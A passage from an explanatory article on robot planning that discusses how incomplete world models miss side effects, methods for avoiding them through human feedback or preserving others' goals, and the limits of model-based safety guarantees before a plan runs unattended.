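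The guarantee depends on the list of effects. If the door has an alarm the modeller didn't think of, the real outcome isn't on the list. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) starts from a model that may lack whole objects and predicates. The robot generates hypotheses about what is missing, plans with a model that includes them, and acts to test them. Fault C calls for this kind of method, though each test is also an action in a world the robot doesn't fully understand.

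### Side effects that the model leaves out

So far, a plan has counted as a failure only if it misses its goal. The robot that delivers both balls but breaks a vase has succeeded by that standard. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) regard such gaps in a model as inevitable, whether people write it by hand or a program learns it.

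One remedy is to ask people for feedback on the agent's actions. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, simulated an agent that has to push a box to a goal as quickly as possible. Its model ignores that pushing the box over a rug makes the rug dirty. The agent learns a penalty for harmful actions from the feedback and plans again. The new route may be slower only up to a limit, which they call slack. To find the smallest slack that avoids all the harm, the agent forbids every harmful action and measures how much longer the task takes.

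The form of the feedback mattered. An agent that asked about 500 randomly chosen combinations of state and action caused much less harm than one that never asked. Corrections, where a person stops the agent and names a better action, needed few samples but constant supervision. Demonstrations of the whole task were less reliable because they contain no information about states the demonstrator never visits.

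The agent learned less well when the researchers removed the floor type from its state description. It received a penalty for pushing the box in one place but not in another, even though its descriptions of the two situations were identical, as with the buildings with the open and the locked door.

Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore also tried having a person change the surroundings, for example by removing the rug, which works even if the agent doesn't know what a rug is. In Gripper, someone could prop the door open, which would make the model correct for the task without editing it. Their methods cover only harm that is undesirable but not safety-critical, so they don't apply to a robot that might injure someone.

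Other methods don't use feedback and try to keep options open. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes giving an agent extra reward for preserving its ability to carry out future tasks. But Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, argue that a plan should preserve what *others* can do. In their example, a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter people can't.

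Their planner receives a list of goals that other agents may want to reach later. After finding a way to its own goal, it checks whether the other agents could still reach each listed goal and adds a penalty for each one they couldn't. The plan with the lowest total penalty blocks as few of these goals as possible, or the least important ones if the goals have different weights.

They tried this in a small world where a robot truck has to reach a factory. The truck leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter an oily square. A beaver has two goals and a raccoon has one. The truck can clean up to three squares. The ordinary plan took half a second to find and blocked all three goals. The plan that took the animals into account blocked only one, but took 38 seconds to find.

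Minimising the number of changed facts was a poor substitute. It cut the number from 17 to 13, but the animals still lost all three goals. In a floor-painting task, it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open, because a small change can be in the wrong place. The truck world suits the method unusually well, though. In seven of the 12 test problems, the ordinary plan blocked none of the listed goals, so the extra planning time brought no benefit by this measure.

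Klassen and colleagues note that, to protect against a harm such as breaking a vase, the model must be able to represent it. Hand-written planning models often can't, because modellers include only what the task needs. A modeller who wants this protection has to include details that no plan requires.

### Guarantees that rest on a world model

Proposals for making AI systems safe raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. They use a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave; a safety specification, which describes what must or must not happen; and a verifier, which establishes that the system satisfies the specification *with respect to the world model*. In planning, these correspond to the domain model, a safety property and a model checker.

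However, such a proof covers only the model. With fault A, even a correct proof that the five-step plan succeeds doesn't show that the plan will work on the real robot.

The proposal gives a partial answer by not requiring the world model to be complete. How much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. It should cover all potential effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate them by allowing more outcomes than can really occur. The verifier may also use a set of models or a probability distribution over them. The robustness of 0.82 for the seven-step plan is a small guarantee of this kind.

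Overapproximation works well for safety properties, because a property that holds in every outcome the model allows also holds in the world, provided the real outcome is among them. But a model that permits too much doesn't necessarily overapproximate. Fault A permits a second pick but predicts only one outcome for it, a hand holding both balls, and omits the real one, in which ball2 is still on the floor. To overapproximate, `pick` would need both outcomes, and probably a third in which the robot drops ball1.

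The dispute is then over whether anyone can justify claiming that no relevant outcome is missing. An explicit model helps, because people can read it and argue about each line, which they can't do with unwritten assumptions. But experience with planning models gives little reason for confidence in such an audit. In the repair experiments by Lin and colleagues, more than half of the seeded errors survived on average, and card games and box-pushing puzzles are far simpler to model than a general AI system's surroundings.

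Planning researchers have worked on parts of this problem in 2025 and 2026. The strategies of Percassi and colleagues come with a proof for every combination of listed effects. In 2026, the organisers of ICAPS's *Workshop on Reliability In Planning and Learning* widened its scope to include high-stakes settings that call for "explicit world models and planning as strict guardrails for safe deployment". Its programme included a method for verifying the safety of learned action policies and a talk on learning symbolic world models from raw data. A learned model could contain many more predicates than a person would write, which would help with vases and doors, but somebody would have to check those predicates too.

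### Before a plan runs unattended

How much a modeller should show before leaving a robot alone depends mostly on whether anyone can undo a failed action:

| After a failed action | Example | What to show first |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can recover | the gripper misses a ball | The plan passes in a validator, similar plans have worked in the world, and a monitor stops the robot after a few failed attempts. |
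| A person can put it right | the robot is stuck behind a locked door | In addition, the model rejects a negative test plan for each precondition that the plan relies on, the plan works under the doubts that the modeller has listed, and someone is available to help. |
| Nobody can put it right | the robot drops a glass ball | In addition, the safety property holds for every listed outcome, sensors confirm the preconditions in the world just before the action, and people who know the place have looked for harm that the model can't represent. |

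For rubber balls, a robustness of 0.82 may be good enough, since the monitor will catch the failures. For glass balls, the same robustness would mean breaking something in up to one run in five or six. A long record of success is also weaker support here, because even a 1% failure rate may be far too high when the harm is permanent. The ICAPS workshop lists settings where trial and error is impossible because a single failure can cause unacceptable harm, and where realistic simulation may also be impractical. If the modeller can't show everything in the last row, a person should approve the action when the robot reaches it.

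The planner can help by avoiding such actions. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) lets the modeller state a condition that must be false throughout the plan. Its techniques also recognise states from which the condition has become unavoidable, so the planner can backtrack earlier. The order of actions also matters. If the modeller doubts whether the gripper can hold a heavy ball, the robot should lift a heavy rubber ball before a glass one.

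Someone who knows the physical objects has to decide which row an action belongs in, because the model doesn't contain enough information to tell. In Gripper, picking up a ball after dropping it restores every fact in the model, so any program that reads only the model will classify `drop` as reversible, even if the balls are glass and would break.
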